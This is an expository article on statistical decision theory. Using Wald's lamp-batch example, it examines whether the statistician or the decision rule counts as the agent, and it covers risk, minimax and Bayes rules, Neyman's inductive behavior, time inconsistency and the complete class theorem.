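# Whether the statistician or the decision rule is the agent in statistical decision theory

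## Wald's decision problem and the parties in it

Statistical decision theory is the part of mathematical statistics that treats the use of data as a choice among acts. Abraham Wald developed it between 1939 and his death in 1950. Until then, statisticians had concentrated on testing hypotheses and estimating unknown quantities. According to MacTutor's online biography *Abraham Wald*, his 1939 paper treated both as special cases of one "statistical decision problem" and already defined most of the theory's vocabulary. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli 2011) describes this as a change of outlook, since a statistician who had solved a problem in Wald's sense knew what to do and not merely what to say.

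Two things in the theory could be called the agent, in the ordinary sense of whatever acts and makes decisions. One is the *statistician*, Wald's name for whoever compares ways of acting on data and adopts one of them. The statistician can be a person, a firm or a government planner. The other is the *decision rule* that the statistician adopts, a function that assigns an act, or a probability distribution over acts, to every possible observation. A statistician may adopt a rule in January and never look at it again, while the rule keeps producing acts until December. Much of statistics doesn't require knowing which of the two is the agent, but the question matters more in machine learning, where a training procedure selects a network for its low loss and people then ask whether the network has goals.

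### States, acts and losses

In an example that goes back to Wald, a manufacturer must either market or withhold a large batch of lamps. Suppose that either 4% of the lamps are defective, which makes the batch good, or 10% are, which makes it bad. These are the two *states*, and the manufacturer does not know which holds. Marketing and withholding are the two *acts*. An inspector draws 25 lamps at random and counts the defective ones. This count, X, is the *observation*. It gives some information about the state, since a bad batch tends to produce higher counts, but any count from 0 to 25 is possible in either state.

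The *loss*, L(s, a), is a number that measures how bad act a is when s is the true state. Suppose the loss is 2 for marketing a bad batch, 1 for withholding a good batch, and 0 for the correct act. Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, lectures from 1941, held that choosing these numbers is neither a mathematical nor a statistical question. The statistician must first decide the relative importance of the possible errors, based on the purpose of the investigation. Wald added that in industrial production one can often express the loss in money.

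A decision rule d assigns an act to every possible count in advance. One such rule is to market the batch if fewer than 3 of the 25 lamps are defective. Because the count is random, so is the act the rule selects. Neyman (1962), in *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, identified this idea as the decisive step in the statistics of the 1930s. Statisticians were used to random variables whose values were numbers, and many found it hard to accept one whose values were decisions. Once they accepted it, they could ask how often a given rule would lead to error in each state, and how much loss those errors would cause on average.

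That average cost is the *risk* of the rule, the expected loss in a given state over all the data which that state could produce:

R(s, d) = E[L(s, d(X))] = Σₓ P(x | s) · L(s, d(x))

For the lamps, the binomial formula gives the probabilities. If a fraction p of the batch is defective, the chance of exactly k defective lamps among 25 is C(25, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁵⁻ᵏ, where C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick k lamps out of 25. With p = 0.04 the chances of 0, 1 and 2 defectives are about 0.360, 0.375 and 0.188. They add up to 0.924, so the manufacturer withholds a good batch with probability 0.076. With p = 0.10 the same three chances are 0.072, 0.199 and 0.266, which add up to 0.537, and the manufacturer therefore markets a bad batch more often than not. A stricter cut-off reduces that error at the price of more good batches withheld:

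| Market the batch if the sample has | Chance of withholding a good batch | Chance of marketing a bad batch | Risk if good | Risk if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than 3 defectives | 0.076 | 0.537 | 0.076 | 1.074 |
| fewer than 2 defectives | 0.264 | 0.271 | 0.264 | 0.542 |
| no defectives | 0.640 | 0.072 | 0.640 | 0.144 |

The last two columns show the probability of each error multiplied by its loss, which is 1 for withholding a good batch and 2 for marketing a bad one.

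Hypothesis testing and estimation fit the same framework. In a hypothesis test, the acts are to reject the hypothesis or not to reject it. In estimation, the act is to name a number, and if the loss is the squared error, the risk is the mean squared error. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, work through both cases and find a loss function implicit in the usual conventions for experiments. A researcher who allows a 5% chance of a false positive and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect implicitly assigns a false positive four times the loss of a missed effect.

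### Comparing rules

No cut-off in the table is best in both states, as is usually the case. A rule that does well if the batch is good does worse if the batch is bad, and the statistician does not know which it is. Wald still offered several ways to compare rules.

The least controversial approach is to reject any rule if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The remaining rules are called *admissible*. Tossing a fair coin to decide about the batch has risk 0.5 if the batch is good and 1 if it is bad. The cut-off of fewer than 2 defectives has lower risk in both states, so the coin is inadmissible. In the lectures, Wald saw scarcely any argument against requiring a rule to be admissible, but noted that many rules usually meet this requirement. All three cut-offs in the table are admissible.

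A statistician who is willing to put probabilities on the states can use a *Bayes rule*, which minimizes the risk averaged over that prior distribution. (A Bayes rule is a rule for acting, unlike Bayes's theorem, which is a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.) Let π be the prior probability that the batch is bad. The average risk is then 0.076(1 − π) + 1.074π for the cut-off at fewer than 3, and 0.264(1 − π) + 0.542π for the cut-off at fewer than 2. The two are equal at π ≈ 0.26, so a manufacturer should prefer the lenient cut-off if they think bad batches are rarer than that, and the stricter one if they think bad batches are more common. Wald doubted that anyone could meaningfully construct such a prior in general, but Bayes rules later became central to the theory because of the complete class theorem.

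Without a prior, the statistician can use a *minimax* rule, one whose worst-case expected loss is as small as possible. Of the three cut-offs, fewer than 2 has the smallest maximum risk, 0.542. A randomized rule can lower the maximum further. If the manufacturer markets the batch when the sample has no defectives, withholds it when there are two or more, and withholds it with probability 0.36 when there is exactly one, the risk is about 0.399 in both states. This equality is expected, because Wald had shown that under certain conditions a minimax rule has constant risk. He valued this property because the user then knows the size of the risk without knowing the state. In the lectures, Wald called the minimax rule "best", but granted that other definitions would also be reasonable. Statisticians seldom use randomized rules in practice. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical decision theory*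 remarks that drawing random numbers to reach a decision complicates the work and may even look unscientific.

### The statistician as a player

Wald's wording leaves little doubt that the statistician decides. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, explains the loss as what results when a certain distribution is the true one and "the decision is made by the statistician". There he also refers to the class of "decision functions at the disposal of the statistician". In his earlier lectures, he writes that "we make our decisions according to a statistical decision function", and the statistical problem is to choose that function well. Contemporaries read the theory this way too. Giocoli recalls the economist Jacob Marschak's 1946 remark that for Wald being a "statistical man" implied being an "economic man", the self-interested chooser of economic theory.

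The game theory that Wald borrowed contains the same division. In a zero-sum game for two players, one side's gain is the other side's loss, and a *strategy* is a complete plan for playing. Wald saw that a statistical decision problem has this form. In Lyapunov's *Statistical game*, the first player is Nature, whose strategy determines the random process behind the data, and the second is the statistician, whose strategy is a decision rule. In Lim and Park's version, in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), Nature picks a probability distribution over the states and the decision maker picks a rule. If each choice is the best reply to the other, the decision maker's rule is minimax, and Nature's distribution is a "least favorable prior", the one that makes the decision maker's problem hardest.

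In the lamp example, suppose Nature makes the batch bad with probability 0.485. A manufacturer who then finds exactly one defective lamp has the same expected loss from marketing as from withholding, and no rule brings the average loss below 0.399. The randomized rule described above keeps the expected loss at 0.399 whatever Nature does. Neither player can gain by switching, so 0.399 is the value of the game.

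In this picture the statistician is a player and the rule is the player's strategy, like a chess player's prepared opening. The analogy suggests that the statistician is the agent and the rule is something the agent uses. But being a player in the game does not prove agency, because Nature also has a strategy and a payoff, and Wald did not believe that Nature wanted anything. In a 1950 passage that Giocoli quotes, Wald conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, and defended only the policy of behaving as if it did. Wald's phrases about the statistician are good evidence of how he thought of the theory, but he wrote them while stating theorems and had no reason to ask what would follow if the rule were a machine.

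### Bearing the loss, selecting the rule, executing it

Part of the difficulty is that "agent" can refer to several roles. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, introduces Wald's central figure as a "planner (or decision maker or agent)", which is common usage among economists and harmless for most purposes. But "agent" could mean the person who bears the loss, the one who selects the rule, or the one who executes it.

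Whoever bears the loss is worse off when the act turns out wrong. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* assigns the loss to the statistician, who pays a "fine" for each error. The lamp manufacturer bears a loss when a good batch stays in the warehouse, but so do customers who take home a bad one. The decision maker and the party that bears the loss are easier to tell apart in medicine. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, treats the clinician as the decision maker, who adopts a "statistical treatment rule", a function from trial data to treatments. The patient bears the loss if the treatment does not work.

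Sometimes one person selects the rule, but the expected losses belong to a whole profession. The American statistician Leonard Savage proposed reading the minimax rule as a compromise within a group whose members hold different priors. Armstrong and colleagues apply this idea to a researcher who runs an experiment on behalf of the specialists in a field. Each specialist evaluates the proposed rule by averaging its risk over their own prior, and the researcher looks for a rule that none of them will regard as a serious mistake.

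*Selecting* means comparing candidate rules by their loss and keeping the better ones. In the example, whoever drew up the table of cut-offs and picked a row did the selecting. That person had to know the losses, the two possible defect rates and the binomial formula, but could select a rule before anyone opened a crate.

*Executing* means producing the act that a rule assigns to the observation. The inspector counts two defective lamps, looks at a card that reads "fewer than 3: market", and sends the batch out. The inspector need not know what went into the table, including the 10% state or any other cut-off, and need not form an opinion about whether the batch is good. Manski stresses this last point about decision functions in general. They map data to acts, and Wald's definition does not require an intermediate conclusion about the true state, although some decision functions include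 one.

The rule is a function, so it cannot itself ship lamps or take any other action. Anyone who proposes the rule as the agent must mean the rule together with whatever carries it out, such as an inspector with a card or a sorting machine with a counter.

A change in the losses can change which rule the manufacturer selects, but not how the inspector executes the rule on the card, which depends only on the count of defectives. Suppose the manufacturer believes that 15% of batches are bad and has therefore chosen the cut-off at fewer than 3. Then a new law raises the loss from marketing a bad batch from 2 to 10. The prior probability of a bad batch at which the two cut-offs have equal average risk falls from 0.26 to about 0.07, so a manufacturer who repeats the comparison will switch to fewer than 2. The inspector will go on marketing batches with two defectives until somebody replaces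 the old card.

In the lectures, Wald imagines two statisticians, S and S′, who test the same hypothesis on the same long series of samples, each with a different criterion for rejecting it, and compares how often they are right and wrong. The statisticians affect these records only through their criteria. A reader of the records could not tell whether S had devised the criterion after long thought or come across it by chance.

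A rule that is selected once can also be executed many times. Neyman describes the buyer's side of the lamp problem, in which a large consumer organization receives goods in lots and accepts or rejects each lot based on a sample. He imagines a thousand lots of shoes being inspected in various cities. If the organization applies one fixed cut-off to all of them, it has made one selection and executed it a thousand times.

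Wald's wartime work gives a real case in which different parties did these jobs. In early 1943, as Giocoli recounts, US Navy captain Garret Schuyler complained that statisticians demanded far too many rounds for comparing methods of firing naval shells. An experienced ordnance expert, he said, would see after a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that the trial could stop. By April Wald had devised a test that met the complaint. After each observation it prescribes one of three acts: accept the hypothesis, reject it, or fire another round. The Navy paid for the shells and bore the consequences of any wrong conclusion, Wald worked out the rule, and the crew at a proving ground could apply it without being able to derive it. A function that Wald had fixed beforehand determined when to stop, though an observer who saw the crew stop early when the evidence was lopsided, and continue when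 it was not, might well have credited them with the expert's judgment.

People who execute rules can often select them as well, so the two roles overlap in practice. Lim and Park mention a regulator with a published approval rule that rejects a drug even though the trial data satisfy every condition in the rule. A sorting machine with a counter cannot depart from its rule in this way. Whether a person who does follow such a rule is still deciding anything is disputed. The owner of a small workshop may do all three jobs in one morning, and the word "agent" easily applies to that person.

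When the jobs fall to different parties, each has some claim to be called the agent, but each claim has a weakness. The patient who suffers under a poor treatment rule has a great deal at stake but may have done nothing. The inspector sends out the batch, and lamps reach customers only through some such act, but the inspector may not know what the cut-off is for. The manufacturer chose the cut-off for its consequences but may take no part in shipping the batch. Which party is the agent depends on whether agency comes from having something to lose, choosing the rule, or producing the act.

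## Choosing a rule in advance and choosing an act once the data are in

The lamp manufacturer chose a cut-off before anyone opened a crate, and the inspector applied it once the count was in. The manufacturer could instead have waited for the count and then chosen between marketing and withholding the lamps. Statisticians have reason to care whether the agent is the person who adopts the rule or the person who faces the observation mainly because choosing in advance and choosing afterwards can lead to different acts. Under simple conditions, a Bayesian will choose the same acts either way, but someone who uses the minimax criterion may not, and in the lamp example the difference is large.

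### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald devised for the Navy in 1943, leaves the person who executes it very little to decide. In the lamp example, 4% of lamps are defective in a good batch and 10% in a bad one. Suppose the manufacturer will tolerate each kind of error about 5% of the time. Instead of testing a fixed sample of 25, the inspector draws lamps one at a time and keeps a running score that starts at zero. A defective lamp is 2.5 times as probable in a bad batch as in a good one, so each one adds ln(0.10/0.04) ≈ 0.916 to the score. A working lamp is slightly less probable in a bad batch, so each one changes the score by ln(0.90/0.96) ≈ −0.065.

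The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the lamps drawn so far if the batch is bad, divided by their probability if it is good. Sampling stops when the score reaches 2.94 or −2.94, the logarithms of 19 and 1/19. The inspector withholds the batch at the upper bound and markets it at the lower bound.

The number 19 is 0.95/0.05. Every sequence of lamps that ends in withholding is at least 19 times as probable in a bad batch as in a good one. The same ratio holds when the probabilities of all those sequences are added up, so the chance of withholding a good batch is at most one nineteenth of the chance of withholding a bad one. Since the latter is at most 1, the chance of withholding a good batch is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. The same reasoning limits the chance of marketing a bad batch.

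Three defectives in a row bring the score to 2.75, which is not quite enough, and a fourth takes it to 3.67. In the other direction, 46 working lamps in a row are enough to market the batch. The manufacturer could do the arithmetic beforehand and hand the inspector a card that starts like this:

| Defectives so far | Withhold the batch | Market the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not yet | at 46 working lamps |
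| 1 | not yet | at 60 working lamps |
| 2 | not yet | at 75 working lamps |
| 3 | not yet | at 89 working lamps |
| 4 | if all 4 are among the first 15 lamps | at 103 working lamps |
| 5 | if all 5 are among the first 30 lamps | at 117 working lamps |

By Wald's approximation, the inspector will examine about 105 lamps on average if the batch is good and about 79 if it is bad. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates would need roughly 185. Giocoli notes that Wald's 1945 paper on the method did not establish that the test needs the fewest observations possible on average, but the Navy had asked for a reduction of this size.

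The inspector still does skilled work, such as drawing lamps at random and judging whether one that flickers counts as defective, but none of it involves comparing losses. Nobody can know beforehand whether the inspector will market this batch, but the manufacturer settled what would happen for every possible sequence of lamps when they adopted the card. Wald also located the decision in the adoption of the rule. Lehmann (1995), in *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy*, quotes a passage from Wald's 1950 book in which Wald treats adopting a decision function as itself a piece of "inductive behavior", because it fixes how the experiment will run and how it will end.

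### Inductive behavior and its critics

Neyman coined the phrase "inductive behavior" in 1937 to help explain confidence intervals, and he defended it at length in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* (1957). There he argued against the common view that scientists reason inductively from data to conclusions. He found three mental processes in the last stage of research. The scientist recalls the hypotheses that might account for the data, deduces what each implies, and then performs an "act of will", a decision to behave in a certain way from then on.

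Neyman's first illustration came from a textbook by Ronald Fisher, the leading British statistician of the time and a determined opponent of this view. In an experiment on crossing mice, Fisher had calculated that departures as large as those in the data would occur less than 1% of the time if the hypothesis were true. He concluded that they were "not fortuitous". Neyman pointed out that this does not follow, because events with a probability of 1% do happen. He thought Fisher had taken a calculated risk and resolved to plan later experiments as if mice of different genetic types differed in their chances of survival.

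A conclusion in this sense need not be a belief. According to Neyman's 1950 textbook, which Lehmann quotes, accepting a hypothesis "means only to decide to take action A rather than action B". For example, when Neyman flew on holiday, he was firmly convinced that the plane would not crash, but he bought accident insurance anyway.

So far this seems to make whoever acts on the data an agent, since an act of will needs someone to perform it. But Neyman also wanted scientists to choose their rules beforehand, by what he called the performance characteristic, the probabilities with which a rule leads to each act in each state. For a rule about the Salk polio vaccine, these include how often it would lead to mass vaccination if the vaccine were dangerously toxic, and how often it would lead doctors to abandon the vaccine if it protected 95% of children. Anyone who knows these probabilities for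 all the available rules can pick the one that suits their own preferences and beliefs.

Neyman objected to Fisher's practice of rejecting a hypothesis whenever a calculated probability fell below 1%, whatever the problem, which he found much too automatic. He thought someone should first choose the level for each problem by weighing how bad each kind of error would be and the chance of missing a real effect. He had no objection to applying the rule mechanically after that. Neyman (1977) makes a similar division in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, where he treats what counts as success as a subjective matter outside mathematics, and deducing the rules that lead to it as a problem for mathematical statistics.

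In the 1957 paper, Neyman describes his own research on how galaxies are distributed in space. After comparing their model with photographs of the sky, he and his colleagues more or less abandoned it. They then weighed several ways of modifying it and decided to try it again with different assumptions about observational error. Neyman calls both decisions acts of will. He and his colleagues made them after seeing the data, and no rule fixed beforehand prescribed either one. In his theory, he uses the same phrase for choosing a rule before the data are in.

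Fisher thought Wald's scheme suited factories rather than science. His *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), whose summary appears in Error Statistics' *R.A. Fisher*, objects to treating tests of significance as "some kind of acceptance procedure", like the lamp inspector's, that leads to decisions in Wald's sense. In a line that Giocoli quotes, Fisher wrote that in science "we introduce no cost functions for faulty judgments", and he did not assume that anyone could evaluate the consequences of such errors. The objection is serious because a manufacturer can put a price on a bad batch, but a geneticist with a mistaken theory of inheritance cannot list the people who will rely on it, let alone say how it will harm them. Wald's method selects a rule by its risk, which is undefined without a loss function.

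Fisher also suggested that the approach suited Russian and American habits of mind. Egon Pearson, who had developed the theory of tests with Neyman, replied that the original heresy had been his own. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, traced the loss function to Laplace and Gauss. Gauss compared estimation to a game of chance in which one can only lose, and conceded that his choice of squared error as the measure of loss was partly a matter of discretion. Neyman also compared Fisher's work on the design of single experiments to tactics, and Wald's work on sequences of experiments to strategy.

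Neyman's most effective reply concerned field trials that Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates had recommended in the 1930s, which tested several treatments in combination with three or fewer repetitions. If the data showed no significant interaction between the treatments, the analyst was to assume there was none and judge each treatment by its average effect. Yates wrote that the averages "may be taken" as the appropriate measures. Neyman asked whether this was inductive reasoning or a decision to take a certain action. He had shown in 1935 that with only three repetitions the procedure could produce entirely misleading results far more often than the official significance level implied, and he was pleased to find Fisher considering six repetitions two years later. Fisher and Yates had been following a rule, though they didn't call it one, and it had error rates even if no one calculated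 them. But the example does not answer Fisher's point about losses, because one can calculate how often a rule misleads without being able to say how much the errors matter.

Part of the quarrel was over the word "decision". Allan Birnbaum distinguished two senses of the word in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory* (1977). A behavioral decision is a decision to act in some way, such as to withhold a batch. An evidential decision is a decision that something is so, or at least that the data are good evidence for it, as when a geneticist "rejects" a hypothesis in a research paper. Birnbaum thought most scientific use of the standard methods was evidential.

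The two readings require different things of whoever executes a rule. The inspector can withhold a batch without having an opinion about it, but to conclude that the batch is bad, someone must look at the score and form a judgment. Neyman did not always keep to the behavioral reading. Lehmann cites a 1961 paper on galaxies, co-written by Neyman, that reports "strong evidence" that some clusters are unstable. Lehmann thought Neyman went too far in denying that the outcome of a test has any bearing on knowledge.

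It is also easy to confuse the two readings and get the numbers wrong. The sequential test's 5% error rate describes the rule over all the sequences of lamps it might meet, not the probability that a batch is good once the inspector has withheld it. Suppose 15% of batches are bad and the score stops exactly at the upper bound. The data multiply the odds that the batch is bad by 19, from 0.15/0.85 to about 3.4, which leaves a 23% chance that the withheld batch is good. Neyman made a related point with two tosses of a fair coin. The probability of exactly one head is 1/2, but after two heads it makes no sense to say that 2 equals 1 with probability 1/2. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) attributes much of the long controversy over these tests to confusion about how error rates calculated before the data are seen should guide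 inference afterward.

### Why a Bayesian gets the same acts either way

A statistician who puts prior probabilities on the states can adopt a Bayes rule in advance. Alternatively, they can wait for the observation, use Bayes's theorem to turn the prior into a posterior distribution, and take the act with the smallest posterior expected loss. Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, calls it a famous finding that the second procedure, applied to each possible observation, solves Wald's problem of minimizing average risk.

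The proof only rearranges a sum. Let π(s) be the prior probability of state s. The average risk of a rule d is

r(d) = Σₛ π(s) Σₓ P(x | s) · L(s, d(x))

Changing the order of summation gives

r(d) = Σₓ Σₛ π(s) · P(x | s) · L(s, d(x))

By Bayes's theorem, π(s) · P(x | s) equals P(x) · π(s | x), where P(x) is the overall probability of the observation and π(s | x) is the posterior probability of the state. Therefore

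r(d) = Σₓ P(x) · [ Σₛ π(s | x) · L(s, d(x)) ]

The expression in brackets is the expected posterior loss of the act that d assigns to x. Each observation has its own bracket, and the only part of the rule that affects it is the act for that observation. To make the whole sum as small as possible, one makes each bracket as small as possible, which is what the statistician who waits does with the one bracket that turns out to matter. Conversely, suppose a rule assigns a worse act to some observation that has a positive probability. Changing that one act would lower the total, so the rule did not minimize average risk in the first place. (If there are infinitely many states or observations, integrals replace the sums, and the proof needs a condition that allows one to change their order.)

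The lamp example confirms this. With a sample of 25 and a 15% prior probability of a bad batch, a manufacturer who compares whole rules chooses to market if there are fewer than 3 defectives, with an average risk of about 0.226. A manufacturer with the same prior could instead wait for the count. After two defectives, the probability that the batch is bad is 0.20. The expected loss is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 from marketing and 0.80 from withholding, so they market. After three defectives, the probability is 0.40 and the expected loss is 0.80 from marketing and 0.60 from withholding, so they withhold.

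The two approaches differ in the amount of work. A sample of 25 has 26 possible counts, so there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, rules for marketing or withholding based on the count. The manufacturer who waits for the data makes a single comparison. Manski observes that finding the best rule in Wald's sense is often intractable, even though the problem is well defined, because it requires averaging over samples, dealing with all the states, and then searching through all the rules.

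For a Bayesian, then, it makes no difference to which lamps reach the shops who the agent is. Given the same count, a manufacturer with a card, a manufacturer who throws the card away, and an inspector who shares the manufacturer's prior and losses will all make the same decision.

### Why minimax can give different acts

Without a prior, the agreement can fail. Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, consider an agent whose uncertainty is a set of probability distributions, with no weights on them, and who wants to minimize the worst-case expected loss over that set. They begin with an observation that goes back to the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. For example, the two tosses might always match or always differ. Before the first toss, the probability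 that the second will land heads is 1/2. After the first toss, it could be anything from 0 to 1, since nobody knows how the tosses are related. Learning the first result has made the agent less certain about the second, an effect statisticians call dilation.

A small change makes it harmful. Suppose an agent must predict Y, which is either 0 or 1, and loses 1 for a wrong prediction and nothing for a right one. The agent knows that Y equals 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, the agent will see another quantity X, also 0 or 1, which may be related to Y in any way.

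An agent choosing a rule in advance can choose to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be. This rule has an expected loss of 1/3, because Y equals 0 a third of the time however it is related to X. No rule has a lower worst-case expected loss, because X and Y may be unrelated, in which case a prediction of 1 is wrong with probability 1/3 and a prediction of 0 with probability 2/3.

Now suppose the agent waits and sees that X equals 0. X might always equal Y, in which case Y is certainly 0, or always differ from Y, in which case Y is certainly 1. Everything between is also possible. If the agent predicts 1 with probability q, the worst-case expected loss is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is smallest at q = 1/2. The minimax act is therefore to predict by tossing a fair coin, with an expected loss of 1/2. The same reasoning applies if X equals 1.

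So the agent will toss a coin whatever they see, and they know this before they look. They also know that the coin will be wrong half the time, while the rule they preferred in advance would be wrong only a third of the time. Grünwald and Halpern call this *time inconsistency*. It cannot arise for an agent with a single distribution, because the Bayesian proof then applies.

The same happens in the lamp example. A manufacturer with no prior who chooses a rule in advance adopts the randomized minimax rule, whose expected loss is about 0.399 in both states. Suppose instead that they wait for the count and then apply the minimax criterion. They allowed every prior probability of a bad batch, so they must allow every posterior probability too. If they market the batch with probability m, the expected loss is 2m if it is bad and 1 − m if it is good, and the larger of these is smallest at m = 1/3.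 This calculation does not use the count, so the manufacturer will market a third of all batches at random, including some in which all 25 lamps were defective, with an expected loss of 0.667 in either state.

The Bayesian proof minimizes average risk term by term, which is possible because average risk is a sum with one term for each observation. The proof fails here because worst-case risk is the maximum of such a sum over many distributions, and the distribution that is worst for a rule depends on all the acts in the rule. An agent who decides after the observation considers only the worst case given that observation. The worst cases for different observations may come from different distributions, which cannot all be true at once. For example, if Y is certainly 0 whenever X equals 0, then Y must usually be 1 when X equals 1, because Y equals 1 two thirds of the time overall.

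### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, use two games to explain the conflict. In both, the agent plays against a bookie, who chooses a distribution from the set and gains whatever the agent loses. In the early-choice game, the bookie chooses before anyone sees X. In the late-choice game, the bookie chooses after both players see X, and must choose a distribution under which the observed value is possible.

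A rule that is minimax in advance is the agent's equilibrium strategy in the early-choice game, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other does not. Tossing a coin after the observation is the equilibrium strategy in the late-choice game. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency, because an agent who knows which game they are in should play the same strategy before and after seeing X. In the late-choice game, an observation can leave the agent worse off because the bookie sees it too and may make better use of it.

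This tells the agent what to do if they know when their opponent moves. But Grünwald and Halpern grant that in most practical situations there is no bookie, only an agent who does not know the distribution and prepares for the worst. Which game fits must then depend on what the agent thinks could happen between the observation and the act. The lamps seem to fit the early-choice game, because the batch is good or bad before the inspector opens the crate and nobody alters it in response to the count. The manufacturer should therefore stay with the rule they chose in advance. It would be different if a dishonest supplier could see the count and then swap the crates.

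The conflict disappears if the set of distributions meets a condition that economists call rectangularity, which Grünwald and Halpern take from Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. A distribution can be assembled by taking the probabilities of the values of X from one distribution in the set and, for each value of X, the probabilities of Y given that value from any distribution in the set, possibly a different one each time. The set is rectangular if it already contains every distribution assembled this way. The worst cases for different observations can then all hold in a single distribution, so the bookie who chooses late has no advantage over the one who chooses early.

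The set in the prediction example is not rectangular. One of its distributions makes Y certainly 0 when X equals 0, and another makes Y certainly 0 when X equals 1. Combining these gives a distribution in which Y is always 0, which contradicts the one thing the agent knew. The set in the lamp example is not rectangular either, because the same method can give a distribution in which batches with no defectives in the sample are always bad and batches with ten are always good, which is impossible for any mixture of 4% and 10% batches.

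Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular, any rule that is minimax after each observation is also minimax in advance. The converse needs the further assumption that every distribution in the set gives every observation a positive probability. They show why with an example in which Y has three possible values. Under one distribution X always equals 0, and under the other it equals 0 or 1 with equal probability. When X equals 0, all three values of Y are equally probable and any prediction has an expected loss of 2/3. This is already the worst case, so someone who chooses in advance has no reason to care what the rule prescribes when X equals 1, and may adopt a rule with an expected loss of 3/5 there. Someone who chooses after seeing that X equals 1 has a reason to prefer another prediction, which has an expected loss of 1/2.

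Rectangularity is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. Grünwald and Halpern give an example of a set that is not rectangular and still produces no conflict like the one in the prediction problem. Making a set rectangular can also discard information. An agent could make the set in the prediction problem rectangular by adding all the missing combinations. The enlarged set would contain every distribution on X and Y, and tossing a coin would then be minimax in advance too. The agent would be consistent, but only because they had discarded the knowledge that Y equals 1 two thirds of the time.

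### When it matters who decides, and at what time

A minimax manufacturer has a practical reason to let someone else carry out the rule. If the manufacturer makes the decision and applies the minimax criterion again after each count, the expected loss rises from 0.399 to 0.667. An inspector who follows the card without reconsidering it keeps the loss at 0.399. Alternatively, the manufacturer could adopt the least favorable prior, a 48.5% chance of a bad batch, and would then have no reason to depart from the rule after any count.

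Even among Bayesians, the proof of equivalence assumes that the person who selects the rule and the person who sees the data have the same prior and the same losses. Suppose the manufacturer thinks that 15% of batches are bad and the inspector thinks that half of them are. After two defectives, the manufacturer's rule is to market the batch, but the inspector would put the chance that it is bad at 59% and withhold it. Whether customers get lamps from that batch therefore depends on whether the inspector must follow the rule or may use their own judgment.

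The proof also assumes that a rule can assign any act to any observation. Manski points out that research and decision making are often in separate institutions, so the decision maker sees only the researchers' reported conclusions and not the data. Suppose the inspector reports only whether the sample contained any defectives. For a manufacturer with the 15% prior, the chance of a bad batch is still only about 20% after a report of "some defectives", so the best available rule is to market everything. The average loss is then 0.30, compared with 0.226 for someone who has the count. The manufacturer will market even a batch with five defectives in the sample, although the inspector, with the same prior and losses, would put the probability that it is bad at 83%.

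Medicine has an arrangement of this kind. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes how researchers commonly compare an established treatment with a new one. They run a randomized trial and test the hypothesis that the two treatments have the same average effect. If the test does not reject it, the recommendation is to continue with the established treatment. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov have shown that tests with the conventional error rates of 5% and 20% are generally not a satisfactory way to choose treatments. A clinician whose patient has a fatal illness and little to fear from side effects might accept a much higher risk of adopting a useless treatment. But if the only published result is that the test did not reject the hypothesis, the clinician cannot apply a different cut-off, so whoever chose 5% made part of the clinician's decision before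 the trial began.

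## What it shows that every good rule behaves like a Bayesian

The best argument within statistics for calling the decision rule an agent comes from the *complete class theorem*, which Wald proved in the 1940s. Roughly, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, however someone arrived at it. A manufacturer might copy a cut-off for lamps from a competitor or choose it at random. If the cut-off is admissible, there is some prior probability of a bad batch for which a Bayesian with the same losses could have chosen it. One could then argue that the rule has beliefs about lamps and acts on them.

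### The theorem for finitely many states

One rule *dominates* another if it makes the other inadmissible. A set of rules is a *complete class* if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. A statistician therefore loses nothing by searching only within a complete class.

Rougier (2015), in lecture notes on *Statistical Decision Theory*, states the theorem for problems with finitely many states and acts. A rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. His proof also assumes finitely many possible observations and allows the statistician to randomize.

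One direction is easy to prove. Suppose a rule is Bayes for such a prior and another rule dominates it. The other rule has lower risk in at least one state, which has positive probability, and no higher risk in the rest. Its average risk under the prior is therefore lower, which contradicts the assumption that the original rule is Bayes.

This holds only if the prior gives every state positive probability. Ordinary marketing has a loss of 0 if the batch of lamps is good and 2 if it is bad. Suppose the manufacturer could also market the batch with an offer to replace faulty lamps, which has losses of 0 and 1.5. Someone certain that the batch is good would be indifferent between the two. Ordinary marketing is then a Bayes rule for that person, even though marketing with the offer dominates it.

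The other direction uses geometry. Each rule for the lamps is a point whose horizontal coordinate is its risk if the batch is good and whose vertical coordinate is its risk if the batch is bad. The cut-off at fewer than 3 defectives is at (0.076, 1.074) and the cut-off at fewer than 2 is at (0.264, 0.542). A manufacturer who tosses a fair coin to choose between them gets the point halfway between, (0.170, 0.808), and biased coins give the other points on the line segment. A set that contains the segment between any two of its points is *convex*. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a chapter of course notes, proves that the achievable risks form a convex set in a finite problem.

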